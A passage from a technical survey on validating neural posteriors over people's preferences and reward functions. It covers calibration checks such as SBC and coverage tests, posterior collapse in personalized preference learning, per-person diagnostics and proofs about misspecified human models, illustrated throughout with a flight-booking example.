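The argument is weaker for an assistant that acts on the posterior. In the earlier example, a wrong booking costs 100 dollars and a clarifying question costs 5 dollars. With the exact posterior, the assistant asks only after a three-to-two split, and questions and mistakes together cost about 0.45 dollars per traveller. With the overconfident network, which returns 97% after such a split, the assistant never asks, and the cost rises to 0.86 dollars. If the network is so underconfident that the assistant questions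 everyone, the cost is 5 dollars. If mistakes were more expensive, overconfidence could cost more than underconfidence, so which error is preferable depends on how much mistakes cost relative to questions.

Balanced estimators are a direct response to the overconfidence that Hermans and colleagues found. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, start from a method that trains a classifier d to tell matched pairs, in which θ produced x, from shuffled pairs, in which θ and x come from different simulations. The posterior follows from the classifier's output:

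q(θ | x) = p(θ) · d(θ, x) / (1 − d(θ, x))

A classifier is balanced if its average output on matched pairs and its average output on shuffled pairs add up to one. The ideal classifier has this property. Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, with a weight λ that they set to 100:

λ · (average of d on matched pairs + average of d on shuffled pairs − 1)²

Among travellers with a three-to-two split, the two averages add up to 1 if the posterior for the majority objective is the correct 90%. At an overconfident 97%, they add up to 0.96, and the penalty pushes the network to bring the sum back towards 1. Delaunoy and colleagues prove that balanced classifiers tend to be less confident than the ideal one, but only on average, so individual posteriors can still be too narrow. In their experiments, the balanced method had at least the stated coverage for every simulator and number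 of simulations. However, balance does not guarantee an informative posterior, because a classifier that always outputs 1/2 is also balanced and its posterior equals the prior.

Few researchers seem to have run SBC or a coverage test on a posterior over rewards or utilities. The main experiments on AVRIL and *MAVRL* include neither, and the large test on CogFormerV2 concerned how people decide rather than what they want. The benchmark by Hermans and colleagues is a reason to expect some failures, but its problems come from physics and biology and have at most three parameters each.

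### Calibrated for the population, wrong for unusual people

These checks average over all the people simulated from the prior, and even an exact posterior can be systematically overconfident about particular people. Suppose a weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and a person's behaviour amounts to one measurement of it with normal noise, also with standard deviation 1. The exact posterior is centred halfway between the measurement and the population average. Its 80% interval contains the true weight for 93% of people with exactly average weights, but for only 43% of people whose weights are two standard deviations from the average. Averaged over the whole population, the interval contains the true weight 80% of the time.

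Better training can't remove this error, because it follows from Bayes' rule and the prior. An assistant can therefore get a flawless calibration result and still make confident mistakes about people with rare preferences.

*Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier, 2026) applies a test of this kind to a network trained to infer a property of the early universe from the distribution of matter. The network passed the standard coverage tests. Alokda and colleagues then evaluated its posteriors across 1,000 test simulations and examined how those posteriors behaved at a fixed true value. Given two summaries of the data together, the network often produced posteriors that were too wide. They could be even wider than with either summary alone, although more information should narrow a posterior on average. Because an exact posterior can also miss its stated coverage at a fixed true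 value, Alokda and colleagues compared the network with a conventional likelihood calculation. The two agreed well on the centre of the posterior but less well on its tails.

### A network that ignores the person's choices

A network that always returns the prior passes SBC on every parameter and has perfect highest-density coverage. Its 80% region is the same for everyone, and 80% of people drawn from the prior fall inside it. In the flight example, this network returns 50% for every traveller and is right half the time, so its reliability curve is a single, perfectly calibrated point.

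A network that ignores part of the data can also pass. For example, a network that reads only the first of the five bookings returns 90% for the objective that matches this booking, and it is right for 90% of travellers. Modrák and colleagues prove more generally that a network that computes the exact posterior from part of the data passes every check whose test quantity uses no data outside that part. This is a realistic risk for designs with a summary network, which compresses a person's behaviour into a short vector. The rest of the network can be perfectly calibrated on that vector, whatever information the summary network discards.

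Bürkner and colleagues therefore recommend measuring sharpness (how small the credible regions are) alongside calibration. Hermans and colleagues suggest expected information gain, the average of log q(θ* | x) − log p(θ*) over simulated people. In the flight example, using base-2 logarithms, the network that always returns 50% gains 0 bits, the network that reads one booking gains 0.53, and the exact posterior gains 0.96, compared with 1 for certainty. With a complicated simulator, the best possible value is usually unknown, so a low score could mean the network ignores the data or that people's behaviour contains little evidence about their objectives.

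### Posterior collapse in preference learning

Networks that learn from people's preferences sometimes return the prior. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports posterior collapse in variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues' method of encoding each user's comparisons in a vector z.

The experiments used two datasets with artificial users. In the Pets data, users compare descriptions of four animals. The two types of user agree on the best and worst animals but disagree about whether dogs or cats rank higher. The second dataset is based on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses that GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user prefers the response with the higher score on one quality, and there are either two or four types of user.

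To measure collapse, Kim and Kim counted active units, the dimensions of z whose posterior mean varies noticeably from one user to another. If no unit is active, the encoder's output is the same for everyone. They trained with two versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, and three weights on the term that penalises divergence from the prior:

| Language model | Weight on the divergence | Active units, two user types | Active units, four user types |
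|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 91% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0% |

With four user types, the encoder collapsed in every setting. The method then predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as a single reward model for all users.

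Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The first is that preferences over long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. The second is that the reward model also receives the full prompt and both responses, so it can predict many choices without any information about the user. The accuracy of the single reward model supports the second cause. On Poddar and colleagues' test pairs, where the two users always disagreed, such a model could do no better than 50%. In Kim and Kim's data with two user types it reached 62%, which means the users share many preferences.

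With two user types, the encoder collapsed at the lightest penalty on divergence and worked at a heavier one, so the penalty does not readily explain the collapse either. Kim and Kim also name sparse data as a condition for collapse, which is harder to reconcile with their results. When they gave the smaller model only two to four comparisons per user with four user types, 31% of units were active instead of none, but accuracy stayed at the level of the single reward model. Similarly, with two user types, 88% of units were active in the smaller model's best setting, but accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the single reward model.

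### The swap test

Kim and Kim also used a test that doesn't require knowing the user's true preferences. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons, then give the result to the encoder as if it came from a new user with opposite tastes. If the posterior does not change, the encoder's output does not depend on the choices. On the Pets data, the posterior did not change in a collapsed run with the larger Llama model. In a successful run with the smaller one, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same.

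For a network that returns reward weights, theory predicts the exact result of the swap. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and values that are linear in the weights, reversing a choice has the same effect on the likelihood as reversing the sign of every weight. If the prior is symmetric around zero, then

p(θ | reversed choices) = p(−θ | original choices)

An exact network must therefore swap the two probabilities when every choice is reversed. In the flight example, the probability of "cheap" is 99.9% after four cheap bookings and one comfortable one, and reversing all five choices lowers it to 0.1%. A collapsed network returns 50% both times. A learned vector z must also change when the choices are reversed, but it need not change symmetrically, because its coordinates have no fixed meaning.

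The swap test can't establish calibration, because a posterior ten times too narrow also moves when the choices are reversed, and so does the posterior of the network that reads only the first booking.

Kim and Kim turned the test into a training method, swap-guided preference learning. It adds a loss that rewards opposite means and equal variances for the original and the swapped user:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

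Here μ is the mean of z, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, cos is cosine similarity and η sets the balance between the two terms. The method also replaces the normal distribution for z with a more flexible one and changes how the reward model uses z. With four user types, 77–96% of units were active and accuracy rose to about 62%. The loss works mainly in combination with the flexible distribution. On the larger model, 11% of units were active with the flexible distribution alone, and adding the loss raised this to 94%.

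Once the loss includes the swap test, passing the test is weaker evidence that the encoder has learned something about its users. The cosine depends only on direction, so two tiny vectors pointing in opposite directions give almost as low a loss as two large ones. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of learning.

### Test quantities that depend on the data

Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can detect a network that returns the prior, which statisticians long believed was impossible. The limitation comes from ranking only the parameters. SBC can also rank any test quantity f(θ, x), a number that the researcher computes from an objective θ and the person's behaviour x. The argument for uniform ranks is unchanged, because for any given x the true objective is still one more draw from the exact posterior.

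The most useful choice is the log-likelihood, log p(x | θ), which measures how well an objective explains the behaviour. In the flight example, the true objective explains the bookings better than the other one for 99.1% of travellers. The network that always returns 50% draws each objective half the time, so about half its draws explain the bookings worse than the true objective and the rest tie with it. After random tie-breaking, the average rank is about 75% of the maximum instead of the 50% expected under calibration, and a few travellers are enough to show the problem. For the network that reads only the first booking, the average is about 58%, and detecting the difference reliably takes perhaps fifty to a hundred travellers.

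Modrák and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a two-dimensional normal distribution:

- **A posterior equal to the prior.** The parameters passed, while the log-likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. When the researchers split the simulated data into high and low values, the parameter ranks were far from uniform in each half, but the two errors cancelled.
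- **A posterior that ignored one data point.** With three data points, the log-likelihood needed about 20 simulations. With 20 data points, its discrepancy was still small after 1,000, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error fairly quickly.
- **A posterior without correlations.** Each parameter had the right distribution, but the posterior omitted a correlation of 0.8 between them. Ranks of the single parameters passed, and the log-likelihood was the first quantity to fail.

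The missing correlation matters for reward inference because variational methods often treat rewards as independent. A traveller's bookings may show that at least one of price and duration drives the choices without showing which. Checking each weight separately would miss an error in the relationship between the two weights.

TARP has a similar remedy, which is to choose reference points based on the data. Lemos and colleagues tested a posterior equal to the prior on 500 simulations, each with 50 precise measurements of one parameter. This posterior passed with random reference points but failed when they placed each reference point near the first measurement.

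Modrák and colleagues prove that such quantities make SBC complete in principle, because every wrong posterior fails for at least one of them, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the network's. This ratio can't serve as a practical test, since computing it requires the exact posterior. The log-likelihood is a good default, but it can be slow to reveal an error. In one case from a users' forum, a mathematical mistake had distorted the prior, and the log density of the prior revealed it quickly while the log-likelihood did not. But adding many quantities raises the chance of a false alarm.

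The log-likelihood also requires a formula for p(x | θ). The Boltzmann-rational model gives one for simple choices, but researchers often use simulation-based inference because they have no formula. They can then replace the log-likelihood with another number that depends on both the objective and the behaviour, such as the total value that θ assigns to the flights the person booked.

Researchers can't detect posterior collapse even with the log-likelihood if they use the trained reward model as the human simulator. Kim and Kim found that, after collapse, the reward model's predictions were nearly the same with z from the encoder as with random noise. The simulated answers then hardly depend on z, so all values of z have nearly the same likelihood and the ranks look normal. The encoder's posterior is correct for this simulator, but the simulator is wrong because it gives all users the same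 preferences. To find that error, researchers need to simulate users with different reward functions that don't come from the network, or compare the network with a single reward model on choices that weren't used in training.

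## Checks for one person's posterior

A network can pass a check that averages over simulated people and still return a wrong posterior for every one of them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of the simulated travellers fly for business and half for holidays, and their bookings show which. The network overestimates how much business travellers care about price and underestimates it for holidaymakers. To make the errors cancel exactly, let a business traveller's true price weight behave like the smaller of two draws from the network's posterior, and a holidaymaker's like the larger. The ranks of the true weight are then:

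| Travellers | Lowest tenth of ranks | Lower half of ranks | Highest tenth of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 19% | 75% | 1% |
| Holiday | 1% | 25% | 19% |
| All | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The combined histogram is flat, although an assistant using this network would recommend flights that are too cheap to one group and too expensive to the other. A test quantity that depends on the data could reveal the error. For example, the researcher could reverse the sign of the price weight for holidaymakers, so that the two errors add together instead of cancelling. But this works only if the researcher already suspects that the two groups differ.

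An exact posterior gives uniform ranks within any group of simulated people who behaved identically. A researcher can collect such a group when each person makes only five choices between two flights. But long booking records may all differ, so a check for one person then has to use simulated people with similar behaviour, new simulations based on that person's posterior, or a formula for the likelihood.

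### Predicting coverage from behaviour

Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, estimate one person's coverage with a regression trained on many simulated people:

1. Simulate people, run the network on each, and record the share of the posterior that lies below the true value. This is the rank from SBC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
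2. Choose a level, such as 10%, and give each person a 1 if their share is below it and a 0 otherwise.
3. Train a regression, such as a random forest or a neural network, to predict this number from behaviour.
4. Apply the regression to the person of interest. If the posterior is exact, the prediction should be close to 10%.
5. Repeat for other levels and average the squared differences between prediction and level.

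To see how large a difference chance can produce, the researcher many times replaces the shares with new uniform random numbers and retrains the regressions. Once trained, the regressions work for any new person. In the example above, those trained on the original shares would predict 19% for a business traveller and 1% for a holidaymaker at the 10% level.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted an outcome that depended on two correlated inputs, using a model that was given only one of them. The model's ordinary rank histogram for 200 test cases looked flat. A test that averages the local differences over all cases rejected this model (p = 0.004) but not a model that used both inputs (p = 0.894).

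In another experiment, closer to reward inference, a neural network estimated the rotation angle of simulated galaxies, of which 90% were roundish and 10% elongated. The version with the lowest loss generally fitted the roundish galaxies well but was severely biased for the elongated ones. The local test showed where it failed. The same could happen with a preference that only a tenth of travellers hold, since they contribute little to the training loss.

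The test can miss errors that its regression fails to detect. It also checks only one parameter at a time unless the researcher uses highest-density regions, which can have the right coverage for a person even when that person's posterior is wrong.

### Telling the network's draws from true objectives

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, check all parameters together with a local classifier two-sample test. It rests on the fact that no classifier can tell two identical distributions apart. The researcher simulates people and pairs each person's behaviour once with the true objective and once with a draw from the network's posterior. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability d that the objective in a pair is the true one. The ideal classifier returns

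d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / (p(θ | x) + q(θ | x))

For an exact posterior, the classifier's output d is 1/2 everywhere. To check one person's posterior, the researcher draws many samples from it and averages (d − 1/2)² over them. Retraining the classifier on shuffled labels shows how large this average can be by chance.

The value of d also shows where the posterior is wrong. In the flight example, suppose the network returns 97% for the majority objective after a three-to-two split, when the exact posterior is 90%. The ideal classifier gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.97) = 0.48 for the majority objective and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.03) = 0.77 for the minority objective. The second value is well above 1/2, so the network gives the minority objective too little probability.

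On a benchmark with five parameters and 10,000 simulations for the check, each test statistic took 4 to 34 seconds to compute. The multi-parameter version of Zhao and colleagues' method took 9 to 16 minutes. Linhart and colleagues also have a faster variant for normalizing flows, networks that turn normal noise into posterior draws through an invertible function. Its classifiers for measuring chance variation don't depend on the flow, so researchers can train them once and reuse them.

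In a case study from neuroscience, the network inferred four parameters of a model of brain signals after training on 50,000 simulations. SBC on each parameter separately found no problem. A coverage test on all four together did find a problem but could not show where it was. Linhart and colleagues then applied their test to nine simulated signals that differed in one parameter, the gain. The posterior's error was smallest near the middle of the gain's prior range and largest at the edges.

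A weak classifier makes a posterior look better than it is. On the five-parameter benchmark, Linhart and colleagues compared their test with a classifier that had draws from the true posterior. As the network's training set grew, their statistic fell much faster than the statistic from that classifier, which still rejected the posteriors at least 90% of the time. They suspect that the dimension of the data caused the difference, although each observation had only eight numbers, far fewer than a record of a person's choices can contain.

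### Posterior SBC

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, generate new simulations for the person they want to check. Bayes' rule allows a posterior to serve as the prior for the next batch of data, so the steps of SBC also work with one person's posterior in place of the population's prior:

1. Draw an objective θ′ from the network's posterior for the observed behaviour.
2. Simulate new behaviour from θ′.
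3. Give the network the observed and the new behaviour together, and take draws from the resulting posterior.
4. Rank θ′ among these draws.
5. Repeat many times and test whether the ranks are uniform.

Suppose a traveller books three cheap flights and two comfortable ones, and the network returns 97% for "cheap" instead of the correct 90%, but is exact for records of ten choices. Then 97% of the simulated objectives are "cheap". In about one simulation in a hundred, the five new choices are two cheap flights and three comfortable ones, so the full record of ten is tied. The network correctly returns 50% for these ties, but the simulated objective is "cheap" in 78% of them. This mismatch reveals the error, but ties are rare, so detecting it takes many simulations.

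The check can miss an error that stays consistent as data accumulate. Suppose the network treats every traveller as if 78% of the population wanted cheap flights, when only half do. It also returns 97% after this split, but this time it returns 78% for a tie, so it passes. Säilynoja and colleagues consider such consistent errors very unlikely and describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the posterior. Ordinary SBC would catch this error, so it makes sense to run both checks.

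Their case studies show that the two checks can disagree in either direction. In a model of 50 groups with five observations each, a sampler passed ordinary SBC with two mathematically equivalent parameterizations, but posterior SBC showed that each gave biased results on one of two data sets. In a model of hare and lynx populations, ordinary SBC found a problem that came from parameter values the historical data ruled out, and posterior SBC found none. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 repetitions, while posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500.

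The third case study used real data from people making perceptual decisions. Two amortized networks inferred the parameters of two models that combine choices with brain measurements. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. On the real data, the first had minor problems with one of two data sets. The second was badly miscalibrated on both data sets for one parameter, the average time people take to process what they see. The check takes a few seconds with a trained network, but the network must accept twice as much data as the person supplied, so Säilynoja and colleagues trained theirs on data sets of varying length.

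### Checks that use the likelihood

If the researcher has a formula for the likelihood, Bayes' rule provides a check that needs no new simulations. Solving it for p(x) gives

p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must be the same for every objective. If the network is exact, p(θ) p(x | θ) / q(θ | x) is therefore constant too. This is the self-consistency identity. After three cheap bookings and two comfortable ones, the flight example gives:

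| Objective | Prior × likelihood | Exact posterior | Ratio | Network's posterior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.003645 | 90% | 0.00405 | 97% | 0.00376 |
| Comfort | 0.000405 | 10% | 0.00405 | 3% | 0.01350 |

The two ratios for the inexact network differ by a factor of 3.6, so one traveller's bookings are enough to reveal the error. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, uses the variation of this ratio as a measure of approximation error. If there is no formula for the likelihood, a second network can estimate it, but then an error in either network could make the ratio vary.

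The ratio can also correct the posterior, through a method called importance sampling. Suppose 97 of 100 draws are "cheap" and three are "comfort". Weighting each draw by its ratio gives the cheap draws a total weight of 0.3645 and the comfort draws 0.0405, which restores the exact 90% for "cheap".

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few draws carry most of the weight. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The distribution's shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the tail of the weights is. With more than about 2,000 draws, the weighted results are reliable if k is at most 0.7. Above that, the number of draws needed soon becomes impractical.

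The weights are computed only for objectives the network proposes, so they can miss severe overconfidence. If the network returned 99.99% for "cheap" instead of 90%, there would be an 82% chance that none of 2,000 draws was "comfort". All the weights would then be equal, and the check would not detect the error. With two objectives, the researcher can compute both ratios, but when an objective has continuous weights, it is easy to overlook a region the network has left out. Li and colleagues point out that neural posterior estimation tends to give posteriors that are too wide when training is insufficient, and importance sampling works well on these. It works less well on variational methods such as AVRIL, because their posteriors tend to be too narrow.

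### Falling back on a sampler

Li and colleagues combine several checks into a workflow for tens of thousands of data sets. The network must first pass SBC and a comparison of its estimates with the true parameters, which catches a network that returns the prior. Each real data set then goes through up to three steps:

1. The program measures how far the data set's summary vector lies from the average of the training simulations. If the distance is within the range of 95% of the simulations, it accepts the network's posterior.
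2. Otherwise, it applies importance sampling and accepts the weighted draws if k is at most 0.7.
3. If k is higher, it runs a sampler, with the network's draws as starting points.

The first step is the weakest, because it tests whether the data are typical, not whether the posterior is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't mean a better posterior. The business travellers and holidaymakers would mostly pass, since both are common in the simulations. When the likelihood is quick to compute, Li and colleagues suggest going straight to importance sampling instead of using elaborate local tests. This suits reward inference with the Boltzmann-rational model, which has a simple formula for the probability of each choice.

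The requirements of the checks differ:

| Check | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local coverage regression (Zhao and colleagues) | Simulated people who behave like this person | Training regressions, then retraining them on random ranks |
| L-C2ST (Linhart and colleagues) | Simulated people who behave like this person | Training a classifier, then retraining it on shuffled labels |
| Posterior SBC (Säilynoja and colleagues) | A simulator and a network that accepts more data | New simulations for each person |
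| Self-consistency and importance weights | A likelihood and the network's posterior density | One likelihood calculation per draw |

Deistler and colleagues warn that local checks can introduce errors of their own, especially when they rely on another trained network.

All of these checks test the computation under the assumed human model, so they can pass even when that model is wrong. For example, suppose the simulator assumes that travellers follow their objective in 90% of choices, but real travellers do so in 70%. A network that returns 99.9% after a four-to-one split is exact for this simulator. The self-consistency ratio is constant, the importance weights are equal, and posterior SBC passes because its new choices come from the same simulator. A fallback sampler would also return 99.9%.

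### A task where the exact posterior is known

The flight-recommendation task of Qiu and colleagues is small enough for a direct comparison with the exact posterior. Each of a simulated traveller's four weights takes one of five values, so there are at most 625 objectives, and a program can update the probability of each one after every round. The traveller always picks the flight with the highest value under these weights.

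Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model on the exact assistant's recommendations and another on the travellers' true choices. The recommendations are sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds, but they depend only on evidence that the language model also has. The true choices depend partly on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed, which makes them a noisier training signal.

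Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the two copies with the exact assistant, mainly using Google's open 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. They trained linear probes, simple functions that map a model's internal activations to a probability distribution for each of a traveller's weights. Belief divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution, taken as the model's belief, and the exact posterior.

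| Measure | Trained on exact recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the exact assistant's recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Belief divergence after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Belief divergence after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of the model's entropy with the assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Average probability of the model's chosen flight | 0.74 | 0.72 |

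For comparison, a uniform guess has a belief divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 after four rounds, depending on the weight. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the three flights, so the correlations show that the uncertainty of the model trained on exact recommendations tracked the exact assistant's more closely. Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

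A model can recommend the wrong flight because its belief about the traveller is wrong or because it uses a correct belief poorly. To distinguish these causes, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the decoded beliefs into the exact assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained on exact recommendations, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the second model, which evidently encodes information about the traveller that it doesn't fully use. When the researchers overwrote the encoded beliefs, the first model changed its recommendations largely as the new beliefs required, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The second scored 0.52, about the same as a model that never changes its recommendation. In versions based on Llama and Qwen, training on exact recommendations again gave higher agreement, but overwriting beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost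 none in Qwen.

Both models were more decisive than the exact assistant, which gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.46. That probability comes from a softmax over expected values with β set to 1, and is not the probability that the recommendation is right. In the fifth round, the assistant's recommendation matches the traveller's preference 81% of the time. The comparison therefore does not show that the models were overconfident about travellers. A reliability curve against the travellers' true choices would be a better test.

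Tsvilodub and colleagues also made the traveller choose at random in some rounds. One random round had no significant effect on the models' agreement with the exact assistant, but three lowered it significantly. The decoded beliefs became overconfident. For the model trained on exact recommendations, the divergence was 0.52 with one random round and 0.58 with three. Raising the decoded probabilities to the power of about 0.2 and rescaling them, which turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 2.5 to 1, reduced the divergence to 0.083 and 0.059, respectively. The overconfidence may come from the probes, which were trained only on travellers who never chose at random.

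Random choices also mislead the exact assistant, because it treats them as evidence of what the traveller wants. Its recommendations matched the traveller's true preference 68% of the time with one random round and 42% with three, compared with 33% for guessing. A language model whose posterior matched the exact one would have done no better.

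## What proofs say about a wrong human model

Random choices misled the exact flight assistant because its human model was wrong. Several proofs establish which errors in a human model can be detected from behaviour and which lead to a wrong objective.

### Two ways for a human model to be wrong

Let P\* be the distribution of a real person's behaviour, and let P_θ be the distribution that the human simulator produces for objective θ. The simulator is misspecified if no θ makes P_θ equal to P\*, which is the standard definition given in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025). In the flight example, the simulator allows only two kinds of traveller, one who books cheap flights nine times in ten and one who books them one time in ten. A traveller who books them seven times in ten matches neither, so the simulator is misspecified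 for that traveller.

This definition misses errors in interpreting behaviour. Suppose a traveller wants comfort, but their employer's travel rules lead them to book the cheap flight nine times in ten. The objective "cheap" reproduces their bookings exactly, so the simulator counts as well specified even though that objective is wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a definition that covers both cases. A function g turns the person's true reward function R\* into behaviour, while the inference method assumes a function f. With unlimited data, the method arrives at a reward function R_H that satisfies

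f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The model is misspecified whenever f and g differ. If no R_H solves the equation, the behaviour contradicts the model. If a solution exists but differs from R\* in ways that matter, the model fits the behaviour perfectly but the inferred objective is wrong.

### What a posterior does when no objective fits

Under mild conditions, an exact posterior concentrates on the least bad objective as the record grows, even when no objective fits. This objective, called the pseudo-true parameter, is the θ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P\* to P_θ. For the traveller who books cheap flights 70% of the time, the divergence per booking is 0.15 for "cheap" and 1.03 for "comfort", so the posterior concentrates on "cheap".

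That answer is right if the traveller wants cheap flights and is merely less reliable than the simulator assumes, but the confidence is too high. Each booking adds 0.88 on average to the log-odds of "cheap", but would add only 0.34 if the simulator assumed the correct reliability.

The same record could come from a traveller who wants comfort. Suppose this traveller always takes the first flight in the list, and the booking site puts the cheap flight first seven times in ten. If the record omits the order of the list, we can't use it to tell the two travellers apart. After 100 bookings, 70 of them cheap, the odds in favour of "cheap" are 9⁴⁰ to 1 for both. Kelly and colleagues caution that a pseudo-true parameter may not be meaningful and that outliers can strongly affect it.

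A converged sampler returns the exact posterior even for an unusual record. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a trained network is not guaranteed to do so. Its output may not correspond to any Bayesian update of the assumed model when the behaviour is unlike the simulations it was trained on.

For example, Bayes' rule gives each objective a probability of 50% when a record of 50 bookings has 25 of each kind. The simulator produces such a record about once in a trillion runs, so the training data will almost certainly not include one, but a traveller who tosses a coin produces one 11% of the time. The network's output for that record then depends on how it extrapolates from lopsided records. A low loss on held-out simulations doesn't show that it extrapolates correctly, because the held-out records are lopsided too.

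Kelly and colleagues found proofs about misspecification for older simulation-based methods but no equivalent theory for neural ones. They fitted a one-parameter time-series model to data from a very different process, for which the sensible parameter value was zero. Neural posterior estimation did well, but a network that learned the likelihood instead gave a posterior at the edge of the allowed range. They conclude that it is hard to predict how either method will behave in such cases.

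### Any objective can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about people's objectives from their behaviour if we assume nothing about how they pursue those objectives. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy. A policy specifies what the person does in every state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

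Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any objective. Whatever an assistant then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

A less artificial example is the negated pair. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

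(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A traveller who wants cheap flights and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants expensive flights and chooses badly to the same degree. More data can't distinguish them, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Observing the traveller in more environments need not help either, since reversing both the preference and the way the traveller acts on it leaves behaviour unchanged in all of them.

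Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't select a realistic pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. The negated pair needs only a slightly longer program than the original. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One example combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Every compatible pair must contain the information in π, and this one contains little else. A realistic pair must also specify the strength of each human bias, so its program is probably longer.

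This argument has two weak points. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for the claim about realistic pairs, which they state as a conjecture. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that writes the true pair as a single symbol.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A human simulator is such an assumption, because it fixes the planner. The theorem therefore does not apply to amortized inference, but the answers are only as good as the choice of simulator.

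In the flight example, suppose a researcher is 99% sure that travellers match their objective with probability 0.9, and gives a 1% probability to the reverse, in which they match it with probability 0.1. However many cheap flights a traveller books, the posterior for "cheap" never rises above 99%, because the remaining 1% comes from the prior over planners. If the simulator leaves out the reverse possibility, the posterior soon reaches 99.999%.

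Researchers can justify their assumptions about the planner in several ways:

- **Known biases.** The simulator can include biases that psychologists have studied independently, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards.
- **Known objectives.** Researchers can pay volunteers to find the cheapest flight, learn a planner from their choices and assume that it carries over to other objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that an earlier attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps met significant practical difficulties.
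- **Stated preferences.** Researchers can ask people what they want. An answer is also an action, and some planner could turn any objective into any answer, so this works only if people mostly mean what they say. That is a modest assumption, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Why the Boltzmann-rational model can always fit

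Assuming the Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β excludes the negated pair, but an unrestricted reward function can still absorb almost any other error. Skalse and Abate point out that the model can produce every policy in which all actions have positive probability. To find a reward function for such a policy, first set

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β

The Boltzmann formula then returns exactly π(a | s). The reward follows by subtracting the discounted value of the next state s′:

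R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · average of max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. So in a single environment with an unrestricted reward function, no such policy can refute the model. The model can fit a traveller who takes the first flight in the list 95% of the time by assigning a reward for being first, and one who tosses a coin by assigning equal rewards to everything. Under the standard definition, the model is not misspecified in either case.

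The result applies only to policies, where the action depends on the current state alone. A traveller who nearly always alternates between cheap and comfortable flights would refute the model, unless the state includes the previous booking.

### Which errors lead to a wrong reward function

Skalse and Abate also determine how real behaviour can differ from the assumed model while the inferred reward function still meets a given standard. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Their results cover three models of behaviour, including maximum causal entropy, in which people maximise reward plus α times a bonus for unpredictability.

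| Assumed model | When misspecification leaves the best policies right | When misspecification leaves the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Every action has positive probability and the best actions have the highest | People are Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | People follow the same model with a different α |
| Perfectly optimal | Never | Never |

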